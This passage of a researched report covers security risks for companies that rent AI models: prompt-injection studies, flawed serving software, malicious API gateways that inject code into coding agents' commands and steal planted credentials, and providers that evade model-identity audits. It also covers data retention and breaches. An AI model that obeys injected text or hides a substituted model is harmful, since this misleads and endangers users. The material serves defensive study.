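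- In OverThink, researchers hid decoy puzzles in documents that a reasoning model would retrieve. The answers stayed the same, but the model took up to 46 times as long on one set of questions and used far more billable tokens. The company that runs the application may have to pay for them.

InjecAgent's 24% is the share of attack attempts that succeeded, while the 86% is the share of applications that the researchers managed to attack at all, so the lower figure doesn't mean that products have improved since 2023. An application that resists three out of four attempts is still vulnerable to someone who can try repeatedly.

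The weakness comes with S, but the downstream company decides how much harm that weakness can do. If f fetches web pages, strangers can add text to the model's input. If g can send emails or make payments, a wrong answer can lead it to send the wrong email or make the wrong payment. A product that only summarises text pasted in by its own user gives an attacker much less opportunity, even if it uses the same model.

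### Copied flaws in serving software

Marshall and colleagues wrote in 2019 that breaking into the software beneath a model was still easier than attacking the model's learning. A group of flaws that researchers reported in 2025 supports this.

The program that loads a model and manages requests to it often consists of several processes that exchange messages. In 2024, the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack unpacked these messages with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. Llama Stack did not check who had sent the messages, so anyone who could send it one over the network could run commands on the server. Meta replaced pickle with a format based on JSON, which holds only data.

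The same code was already in other programs. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how developers copied files containing the flaw from one project to another, sometimes line for line. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ* lists Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular Max among the programs with the same or nearly identical code. A host that switched between these competing projects for safety could still have had the same flaw.

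Meta's repair did not fix the copied code in other products. Cyber Security News listed Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve as unpatched and SGLang's fix as incomplete. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives the original flaw severity scores of 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, while Cyber Security News gives it 9.8. The danger to a particular host depends on whether an outsider can reach the connection, which a firewall can prevent.

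A downstream company can do little about this kind of flaw except ask its host about it. The company may not know which serving program the host runs, and an attacker's requests to the server don't pass through the company's own filters.

### Flaws in the hosting platform

Some platforms host complete applications as well as models. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and the Chinese platform ModelScope, and found several ways a platform's choices put its customers at risk.

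One weakness concerned runtime logs, the records that a program writes as it runs. Hugging Face hid the button for viewing an application's logs from everyone except its developers, but other users could still obtain the logs of any public application. The researchers' scanner flagged 936 applications whose developers had stored their passwords and API keys as the platform recommended, but whose code might write them to these logs. The researchers checked 500 by hand and confirmed leaks in 94. If the rest were similar, about 176 of the 936 had leaked something. The developers were partly at fault because their programs printed the secrets, but the platform let other users read them. ModelScope avoided this problem by showing logs only to administrators.

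Copying applications also spread other flaws. Hugging Face's official training application, AutoTrain, used a web server that wrote login credentials to its logs by default, and users had made 32,678 public copies of it. An outsider could use a leaked credential to take over an application only if its developer had also turned on a remote editing mode. Gu and colleagues found only 15 public applications on the whole platform that had this mode on and leaked the credential. On Replicate, an official application contained an access key for the company's own Hugging Face account, and the same key appeared in 76 other applications.

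Many more applications ran old versions of Gradio, a popular library for building an application's web page. Gu and colleagues found 139,475 applications, or 14.34% of the total, on versions with at least one known flaw that could let an attacker run code. They checked version numbers but did not test whether each application could be attacked, and some probably never use the faulty function. Still, the developers of these applications had not installed repairs that were already available.

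Websites outside the platform can also inherit its weaknesses. The researchers found 152 websites that displayed a Hugging Face application inside one of their pages. Nine of them still pointed to an application that its owner had deleted, so another user could have claimed the old address and put something malicious on the page. Visitors would have seen content from a trusted domain, even though the site's owner hadn't changed anything.

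### What a downstream company cannot do

A company that rents a model usually can't inspect it, repair its faults or check who has exploited them, as it could with its own software.

A company that rents a model can't inspect the weights for a backdoor or check whether the model descends from a faulty base. It also can't retrain the model to remove a weakness, so it can't use the defence that Wang and colleagues tested. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the weights, and Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Nor can the company search the provider's logs. If an attacker first tries an input on ten other products, the provider may see all ten attempts, but the company sees only its own traffic.

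A company can still work on f and g. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, application developers or users can deploy 20 without the provider's help, and all 20 leave the model unchanged. The other 30 require changes to the model or the system that runs it. A large customer may be able to negotiate a private deployment, in which the model runs on machines that the customer controls or audits. Such deployments are common in finance, healthcare and government.

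The company also can't stop the provider from replacing the model behind an unchanged name. An update that improves the model may still break a product, because the company built f and g around the old one. Suppose a legal tool holds back any answer that begins with "Warning", because the old model marked doubtful answers that way. If the new model writes "Caution" instead, g will let those answers through without reporting an error.

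Updates can also affect security, as Liang and colleagues found for model-copying attacks. Wang and colleagues compared two releases of Google's InceptionV3 image model, from December 2015 and August 2016, which had the same name and architecture but different weights. They made test images that would make all of a customised model's scores almost equal, but only if the model was built on one particular release. On a scale from 0 (perfectly equal scores) to 1 (completely unequal scores), the result was below 0.075 for the targeted release and above 0.751 for the other.

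These images are meant to exaggerate the difference, and the two releases may have agreed on most ordinary photographs. Both releases were also public files, so anyone could compare them. But a company that rents a closed model has no old copy to test. According to Zhou and colleagues, it can only compare the service's new answers with answers it saved earlier, so a company that saved none has nothing to compare them with.

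### Does one repair protect everyone?

Sharing a model also has an advantage, because the provider can repair it once for all its customers. If fifty companies each ran their own model, each would have to repair it separately, and some would never do so.

A provider can fix a flaw for all its customers at once if it controls the flawed part and every product uses the current version. After Carlini and colleagues showed how to recover a model's last layer, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces, and customers did not have to install anything. Hugging Face likewise centrally fixed several of the flaws that Gu and colleagues reported. For flaws in individual applications, Gu and colleagues had to contact the developers, and sent 643 emails. They also told the platforms about 27 applications with apparent backdoors, and the platforms had removed eight by the time the study appeared.

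Products that don't use the current version miss the repair. Some providers let customers pin a product to a fixed, dated version of a model so that updates don't surprise them. Pinning keeps f and g in step with S, but it can also keep the old flaw. In the illustration, suppose that 28 of the 35 exposed products use the current model and seven use a pinned version or their own copy. The provider's repair protects the 28 at once but leaves the other seven exposed. An attacker who reads the repair announcement then knows what to look for in those seven.

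Local copies can stay out of date for years. When Wang and colleagues followed Google's tutorial for their 2018 study, they got a model based on the December 2015 release of InceptionV3, although Google had published a newer one in August 2016. A new base model doesn't change the customised models that companies have already built on the old one. Somebody also has to update each copy of the serving code and each of the 139,475 applications with old versions of Gradio.

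A provider can fix a weakness for all its customers only if a fix exists. Training a model to resist known prompt injections helps every product that uses it, but nobody has yet built a reliable barrier between instructions and data into current models. A fix also doesn't undo earlier damage. If somebody copied an API key from a platform's exposed logs, the key's owner still has to replace it after the platform closes them.

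Central repair therefore helps most with hosted models that have a single current version, and least with open-weight models and the software around them, which people copy freely. A downstream company can get most of the benefit if it pins a version only while it tests the next one. To do this, it must know that the provider has made a change.

### What the EU AI Act makes providers disclose

The European Union's AI Act entitles downstream companies to some of this information. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to maintain up-to-date documentation and give it to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation has to explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own duties under the Act.

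The minimum contents, set out in Annex XII, include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use rules, release date, architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical requirements for integration, and information about the training data. The duty doesn't apply to most models released under a free and open-source licence. It does apply to providers outside Europe that place their models on the EU market, under the scope rules in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition of the Act with the July 2026 amendments.

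These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, notes that the European Commission could use its full powers to enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and that its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks.

The July amendments postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring or credit. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. A downstream company that sells such a system therefore has more time to comply, but its model provider must already supply the documentation.

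The required information would help a company choose a model and plan for its known limits, but it is less useful against inherited flaws. Annex XII doesn't require a list of unrepaired vulnerabilities, the name of the serving program or advance notice of each update. A company that wants notice of updates or security flaws has to get it written into the contract. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations with the security goals of a model service, and found that none covered, from the customer's side, whether the model that answers is the one the customer paid for.

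Supervision is also divided. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments to the Act give the AI Office sole authority over AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. A company that builds on someone else's model generally falls outside that rule, so a national authority may supervise its product while the AI Office supervises the model. Member states had until 2 August 2026 to set up these authorities, but Data Protection Report wrote in July that most were not on track.

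## Can a customer tell which model answers and who handles the request?

A customer can often detect that a service answers differently from the model it advertises, but usually can't tell whether the cause is fraud, a changed setting or an ordinary update. Without outside help, the customer also can't verify the number of hidden tokens on a bill or prove that an answer arrived unaltered.

### Why encryption doesn't keep a gateway out

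To use a gateway, which researchers also call a router or relay, a customer enters the gateway's address in place of the provider's. The customer's software then sends requests over an encrypted connection to the gateway, which decrypts them and sends them to the provider over a second encrypted connection. Encryption stops outsiders from reading either connection, but the gateway can read the text it passes along. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the customer's software can't detect whether the gateway returned the provider's exact answer or a substitute.

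A request may pass through several such companies. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller buys from an aggregator, and the aggregator uses OpenRouter, which sends the request to the company that runs the model. The developer chose only the reseller, but all four can read and change the text.

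Anyone who handles the request can copy it, add hidden instructions, edit the answer or report more tokens than the model used. A reseller also has a motive to substitute a cheaper model. In a hypothetical case, a reseller charges $10 per million tokens for a model that costs it $8. If it secretly switches to a model that costs $1, its profit rises from $2 to $9. A provider that runs the model itself can save money in the same way.

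### What counts as getting the right model

Zhou and colleagues use the term service integrity for what the customer is owed. It requires two conditions to hold for every request x in the customer's workload:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))

M* is the model in the contract, and S is whatever actually answers. A language model's output is partly random, so M*(x) and S(x) each give the probability of every possible answer to x at the provider's published settings. An answer here includes any hidden reasoning that the model generates first and the customer never sees. D measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and ε is the largest distance the contract allows. ε has to be slightly above zero because the same model behaves a little differently on different hardware.

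In the second condition, τ_S(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used, π is the published price formula and c is the amount on the bill.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the contracted model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and the service answers "yes" 60% of the time. The difference, D, is 0.10, so the service fails if ε is 0.02. But a customer who asks only once will probably get "yes" from either model. Suppose also that the service used 3,000 tokens at $10 per million, which should cost 3 cents. If the bill is 3.6 cents, the customer pays for 600 tokens the service didn't use.

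To catch that, the customer needs the true token count. Anyone can estimate the length of a visible answer, but providers of reasoning models also charge for hidden tokens, and Zhou and colleagues cite research that these often outnumber the tokens in the answer by more than ten to one. A dishonest provider can bill for tokens the model never generated, which breaks the second condition, or make the model write useless hidden text, which breaks the first. Under a proposed system called CoIn, the provider would supply a fingerprint of each hidden token so that an auditor could check the total. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of the cheating in its tests, but it works only if the provider agrees to run it.

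### Testing the model's identity

Since one answer reveals so little, tests of identity compare many. The method that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) set out in *Model Equality Testing* has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia.
2. Send each prompt about ten times to a trusted reference, such as a copy of the published weights, and ten times to the service, at the same settings.
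3. Compare answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they match. "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" match at two of three positions.
4. Combine the similarities within and between the two groups into a maximum mean discrepancy score, the measure that Liu, Guo and Dong used to detect model extraction. It is close to zero if the two groups are alike.
5. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and calculate the score again, many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles score as high as the real groups, conclude that the service differs from the reference.

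Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered. Some carried a hidden watermark, and others were quantized, meaning their weights were less precise and so needed less memory and computation. The test's median detection rate was 77.4%.

In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 versions of Meta's Llama models at nine providers, with a stricter threshold of 1%, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. An audit with one set of prompts cost less than $1. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and one of them was about as far from the real Llama as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Percy Liang, who helped develop the test, co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication. The models are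 now old, so the share that failed is weak evidence about today's market.

This test needs a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, the customer can use the published weights. For a closed model, a customer checking a reseller can use the official service, but one who suspects the official service itself can only compare its answers with earlier ones.

A newer test makes each comparison cheaper by asking for very short answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Models that should choose at random pick some options more often than others, and these options differ from one model to another. In an invented example, the official service might pick the number 7 in 30 out of 50 attempts, while the reseller's model picks it in only 12.

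Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another, and reported high detection rates using five questions and 250 requests in total. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models whose costs they calculated, not counting the reference answers, which a tester can save and reuse.

### How a dishonest provider can pass

These tests work best against a provider that replaces the model every time and doesn't expect an audit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the provider tries to avoid detection.

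A provider can save money by replacing the model with a quantized copy. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell original models from quantized ones, but the classifiers were right only around 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% with the same kind of classifier when the models were entirely different. Ordinary tests didn't help much either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on a general-knowledge test, and its quantized copy scored 77.84%. A customer may hardly notice such a small loss.

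The provider can also answer some requests with the original model and others with a quantized copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the service about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag a service that used only the original. When quantized versions of smaller models supplied all the answers, the test caught them less than 20% of the time, far below the rate Gao and colleagues had reported.

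A provider can also recognise the test and send well-known exam questions to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Asking the model its name is even less reliable, because the provider can add a hidden instruction to give a different name.

Finally, a provider can withhold evidence. A customer who has a copy of the right model for comparison can detect small changes much better from the probabilities of individual tokens than from text. But several providers limited access to these probabilities to prevent model extraction, which also made it harder for customers to check which model answers.

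Miao and colleagues' test has some of the same limits. A reseller could learn to recognise the questions. The researchers also used only simulations with a constant switching rate to test their method for estimating how often a reseller switches models. Special hardware that proves which model is running would be harder to get around, but the provider has to install it.

### Harmless reasons for a difference

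An honest provider can also fail a test that compares its answers with those from a known copy of the model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the same two models, with every copy set to choose the most likely token each time. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in software and in how graphics processors do arithmetic.

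Settings matter too. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports how often one audit flagged a service after different changes. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

| What changed | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Temperature, slightly | 8% |
| Temperature, by a large amount | 30% |
| Temperature, to zero | 60% |
| Reasoning effort, between minimum and high | 61% |
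| The model itself | 78% |

The audit usually doesn't flag a small change in temperature, but a change in reasoning effort looks much like a different model. Suppose that, of 100 hypothetical services, 10 have replaced the model, 20 have changed its reasoning effort and 70 have changed its temperature slightly. The audit would flag about 26 services, only about eight of which had replaced the model.

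A customer can rule out some of these causes by using the same settings for both services and testing them at about the same time, so that an update to the official model doesn't make an honest reseller look guilty. But a gateway can override the customer's settings. It can also add instructions or a search tool, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish these changes from a different model.

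A difference in a model's answers can harm the customer even if its cause is technical. A provider that openly sells a quantized model is delivering what it promised, but one that sells the quantized model as the original may break the contract, even though it didn't switch to another model. A busy provider might send some requests to a different version to cope with demand, without meaning to cheat anyone. Showing intent to deceive therefore takes evidence beyond the answers, such as internal records or the seller's own statements.

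### Unofficial resellers

Some resellers use their own keys to offer closed models in countries where the official provider doesn't sell them, and don't disclose where the answers come from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four had shut down by the time the study appeared.

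Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, for a total of 24 combinations. They used a fingerprinting program that sends chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 matched the wrong model. In a separate trial with services the researchers controlled, the program wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of dishonest ones, so random errors are unlikely to explain most of the 11 failures.

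But the 11 failures aren't equally suspicious. Six matched a weaker model or one without the reasoning the customer had paid for. For instance, the model sold as GPT-5 at two resellers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of those resellers charged the full official price. The other five failures matched a close relative of the right model. One reseller's GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5, a substitution that a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make. Clear signs of a cheaper substitute therefore appeared in about a quarter of the 24 cases.

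Even the GPT-5 match leaves some doubt. At those two resellers, the supposed GPT-5 scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official one on a difficult mathematics test. Zhang and colleagues would expect a larger drop from GLM-4-9B. The program may have correctly detected a difference but named the wrong substitute.

Checking only a model's identity can also miss a serious problem. Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% on the official service to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model but turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money.

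Price did not predict how much accuracy a customer lost, though 24 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. In 10 of 48 comparisons, the resellers' token counts varied more than twice as much as the official service's. This could mean that the resellers were switching models or retrying failed requests, but it doesn't prove that they overcharged.

Zhang and colleagues chose the three resellers partly for their popularity and don't apply these rates to the other 14. The findings still matter for research because 116 of the 187 papers had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals, and some may attribute results to a model that never produced them.

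### Gateways that tamper with commands

A wrong answer from a chatbot may mislead its reader, but software agents also act on what a model returns. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains that a model's answers to a coding agent can contain commands and file edits, so a gateway that alters them can change the software a developer is building.

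In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested whether gateways do this. They bought access to 28 paid gateways from online marketplaces and shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They sent a coding agent's requests through each gateway, ran the returned commands in an isolated environment and watched for suspicious activity. They also planted Amazon cloud credentials and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet in the traffic.

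| What the gateway did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a command | 1 | 8 |
| Led to use of a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the gateways injected malicious code. Only one of these was a paid gateway, so the study can't show whether paid services are safer. Most of the gateways came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the sample left out private and corporate ones, so the rate doesn't apply to gateways in general.

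The true number of malicious gateways in the sample may be higher. Two of the gateways that injected code were set up to avoid detection. One injected nothing during the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking and were working in certain programming languages. Other gateways may have had triggers that the researchers never set off. A gateway that copied a credential but didn't use it would also have gone undetected.

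Choosing an honest gateway isn't enough to avoid the problem, because a customer's traffic may also pass through other gateways. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected gateways as decoys, and other people routed traffic through them. The decoys received text from 440 coding sessions, including 401 in which the agent ran commands without asking its user. Whoever controlled the decoys could have changed those commands. Attackers can also break into an honest operator's gateway, as they did with the LiteLLM gateway software in March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

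Liu and colleagues tested four popular agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and none checked whether a gateway had changed an answer. The programs had nothing to check it against. A provider could make this check possible by adding a digital signature to each command, and the customer's software would verify the signature before running the command. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues found no major provider that does this. A signature would expose a gateway that changed a command, but it wouldn't stop the gateway from copying passwords out of a request or prove that the provider had run the model it advertised.

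## What does a company expose by sending its data to an outside model?

Even an honest provider that runs the right model receives a readable copy of everything its customer sends, which may include contracts, source code and medical notes. What a thief or a court could later obtain depends mainly on who keeps copies and for how long.

### Where copies remain

After the model has answered, the text can remain in several places:

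- Abuse-monitoring logs. Providers keep prompts and answers so that they can look for customers who break their rules. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default. They may also hold the verdicts of the safety programs that scanned the text.
- Caches. OpenAI may keep the numbers its model computed from a prompt for up to 24 hours, so that it can reuse them.
- Saved conversations and files. OpenAI's Responses interface, which can remember earlier messages, stores them for at least 30 days by default. Uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date that the customer set.
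- Evaluation sets and fine-tuning data. Companies upload real questions with good answers to test or customise a model. OpenAI keeps this material until the customer deletes it.
- Analytics and billing records. These may hold only names, times and token counts, but they can go to a different supplier.
- Backups. A backup made yesterday still contains a record that the provider deletes today.
- Legal holds. A court can forbid a provider to delete records that it would normally erase.

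Several time limits can apply to one document. If a company uploads a contract to OpenAI and asks a question about it, OpenAI normally deletes the abuse log within 30 days but keeps the contract after that.

### What the main providers promise

OpenAI has not trained on data from API customers since March 2023 unless they opt in. Anthropic's *API and data retention* and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* make similar promises. Storage terms vary more. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from several makers, they depend on the model, as AWS's *Data retention* and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explain (AWS is Amazon Web Services). The standard terms in autumn 2026 were:

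| Service | Ordinary requests | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse logs for up to 30 days | Files, evaluations, fine-tuning data and batches of requests until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic API | Deletion within 30 days | Flagged conversations for up to two years |
| Google Cloud | Caches for up to 24 hours | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days, unless the customer has a master agreement |
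| AWS Bedrock | Nothing for many models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 | Flagged requests to most OpenAI models and all requests to Claude Fable, for up to 30 days |

As of February 2025, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days, according to *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* by Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee. Microsoft could exempt approved customers. These terms may have changed since.

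The same provider can offer its customers very different terms. On the unpaid version of Google's Gemini API, Google uses prompts and answers to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them, according to Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. An employee who tests an idea on a free account can therefore give away data that the firm's paid contract would have protected. Terms also differ between paid products. If a developer lets Gemini search the web through Google Cloud, Google stores search queries derived from the prompt for up to three days. In the separate Gemini Developer API, the same feature stores prompts, added context and answers for 30 days, as Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* explains. In both products, the customer can avoid this storage only by not using the feature.

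Data-handling terms also change quickly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days and have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). With earlier models, this text had stayed inside AWS. AWS has since stopped sharing the text with Anthropic, but it still keeps it for up to 30 days and may review it.

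The terms that govern a customer's data can conflict. Google Cloud requires customers of Fable 5 to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic's documentation says the retained data stays in Google's environment. Google's monitoring rules limit storage for such models to 30 days, but a June 2026 copy of the contract, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, allowed 60. Anthropic's developer documentation says that the company does not retain conversations by default, except with its most capable models. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, however, Anthropic promises only to delete them within 30 days. A customer with strict obligations needs the retention period written into its own signed contract.

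### Why volume matters

Suppose, as an illustration, that a company sends 200,000 requests a day. A provider that keeps each one for 30 days holds

200,000 × 30 = 6 million requests

at any moment. If it keeps them for seven days, it holds 1.4 million. The shorter period doesn't make a break-in less likely, but a thief who copies the store once gets 77% less.

Short retention helps less against an intruder who stays. If the intruder can also read new requests and goes unnoticed for three weeks, another 4.2 million requests are exposed. The total is then 10.2 million with 30-day retention, 5.6 million with seven-day retention and 4.2 million with no retention.

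A large collection of requests can also reveal things that the individual requests don't. For example, hundreds of questions about a rival's accounts from the same legal department in a month could suggest a planned takeover.

The number of companies that hold a copy matters as well. If each of n holders has a chance q of a breach in a year, and the breaches are independent, the chance that at least one holder suffers a breach is

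1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If four companies hold the data, such as an app company, a gateway, a model host and a logging supplier, and each has a 2% chance of a breach per year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. Removing one holder lowers it to 5.9%. These figures assume that breaches are independent, which is rarely true in practice. If all four companies rent machines from the same cloud company, a break-in there could expose all four copies.

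### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention removes the largest of these stores. OpenAI offers it to eligible API customers (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic also offers it, and both companies must approve the arrangement. Fireworks AI, whose breach in November 2026 exposed Notion customers' chats, applies it by default to open-weight models.

The promise covers only storage, so an intruder or a leak between tenants could still expose the text while the model works on it.

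Zero-data-retention agreements don't cover features that need storage. Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days, data from its code-running tool for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. It warns customers with zero data retention not to expect its software to block these features, so a single developer who chooses the cheaper batch service can move a whole set of records outside the agreement. AWS does block one common mistake, because Bedrock refuses requests to models that require retention when the customer's account is set to zero retention. But the setting applies to one region at a time, and a customer who forgets to configure a second region gets each model's default retention there.

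Default settings can also undo the arrangement. According to a December 2025 copy of Fireworks AI's data rules, the company's version of the Responses interface stored prompts, answers and tool calls for up to 30 days unless the developer turned storage off. Google Cloud customers have to turn off storage in one interface, avoid certain search tools and decide whether their own policy permits using models that cache data on disk.

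Even when a customer avoids all these features, the provider can still keep some content. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, even with zero data retention. If its safety systems flagged one request in a thousand, the company in the illustration would have 200 requests flagged a day, or 146,000 over two years. OpenAI keeps images that it suspects show child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for certain models, after written notice.

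Derived data is another exception. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety checks, and Fireworks AI keeps metadata such as token counts. For one Gemini model, Google may analyse patterns of use by turning logged text into anonymised "shingles", a term that usually means short overlapping pieces of a text. Such data reveals much less than the full text but can still show that a company has sent, say, many requests about malware. The provider's promise doesn't cover the fuller derivatives that the customer's own software may produce, such as embeddings, summaries and test sets.

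A zero-data-retention agreement with a model provider does not bind other companies in the chain, such as the operators of outside tools. An app company may have such an agreement and still log every prompt itself. To know how many copies remain, the customer has to ask each company separately.

### Keeping the copy with the customer

Providers have a reason to keep some customer data, because some misuse, such as repeated attempts to get past a model's safeguards, becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic also argues that without monitoring over time, it is hard to notice a criminal using a customer's stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* therefore introduced a 30-day retention requirement in June 2026 for its strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, even for customers that had zero data retention. Anthropic's staff can't read the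 retained text by default, but a small group of reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a log records each access.

Many regulated companies found this requirement hard to accept. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

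OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems can both keep the text in storage that the customer controls. Automated programs search it for patterns of misuse and send alerts. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the details and decides whether to share more. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which alerts go directly to the customer and Anthropic's staff don't have to review them.

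These systems remove the provider's readable store, but the text still exists. If the monitoring window were 30 days, the company in the illustration would have six million requests in its own cloud account. A bank with a strong security team may protect them better than a provider that attracts attackers worldwide, but a small firm that leaves its cloud storage open to the internet would be worse off. Google uses the term "zero data retention" even more loosely for a special cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Argon. For some customers, it counts 30-day logs as consistent with the term because the logs stay in the customer's environment and Google has no right to have people review them.

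### Three ways stored data got out

The Mixpanel breach exposed details of OpenAI's customers but no prompts. Mixpanel discovered the intruder on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. It later clarified that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to its developer site. Zero data retention wouldn't have prevented this, because it covers the text of requests to the model, and Mixpanel held account details.

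DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, exposed text that users had sent it by leaving a database open to the internet without a password. The security company Wiz found the database in January 2025. *Wiz Research Uncovers Exposed DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information* (2025) describes more than a million log entries, starting on 6 January, which included chat histories, secret keys and details of internal systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Wiz's discovery doesn't show whether anyone else had already copied the data.

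The third case involved a court order rather than a break-in. The New York Times had sued OpenAI over the use of its articles, and in May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted. The order covered most ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API traffic. According to OpenAI, it did not affect ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI had no stored text from those API customers to preserve, which protected them in a way that a promise of good security could not have.

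OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved under the preservation order. The magistrate judge then ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a sample of 20 million older consumer chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the decision in January 2026. A lawsuit between other parties can therefore change how long a provider keeps a customer's data.

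### How training data can come out again

If a provider or customer trains a model on the stored text, deleting the original does not remove its effect on the model. Training makes the model more likely to produce the words in its examples, and it may memorise a passage well enough to repeat it.

Membership inference is a test of whether a particular record was in the training data. For a language model, a simple version calculates the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each token:

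loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i, given the earlier tokens)

Suppose a model gives the tokens in a medical note a typical probability of 0.6, which makes the loss 0.51. For a similar note that was not in its training data, the typical probability is 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. The lower loss suggests that the model was trained on the first note. But common phrases also have a low loss, so better attacks compare the note's loss with its loss under models trained without it. Knowing that someone's record was in a hospital's training set may itself reveal an illness.

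*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2017) tested early cloud services with 10,000 shopping records. Its attack judged whether a record was in a model's training data, with a median accuracy of 94% on a model trained with Google's service and 74% on one trained with Amazon's, where guessing would score 50%. Large language models are harder targets because training usually uses most documents only a few times. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that strong attacks could work on them, but with limited success in practical settings. Given one document from the training data and one from outside it, the attacks ranked the training document higher less than 70% of the time.

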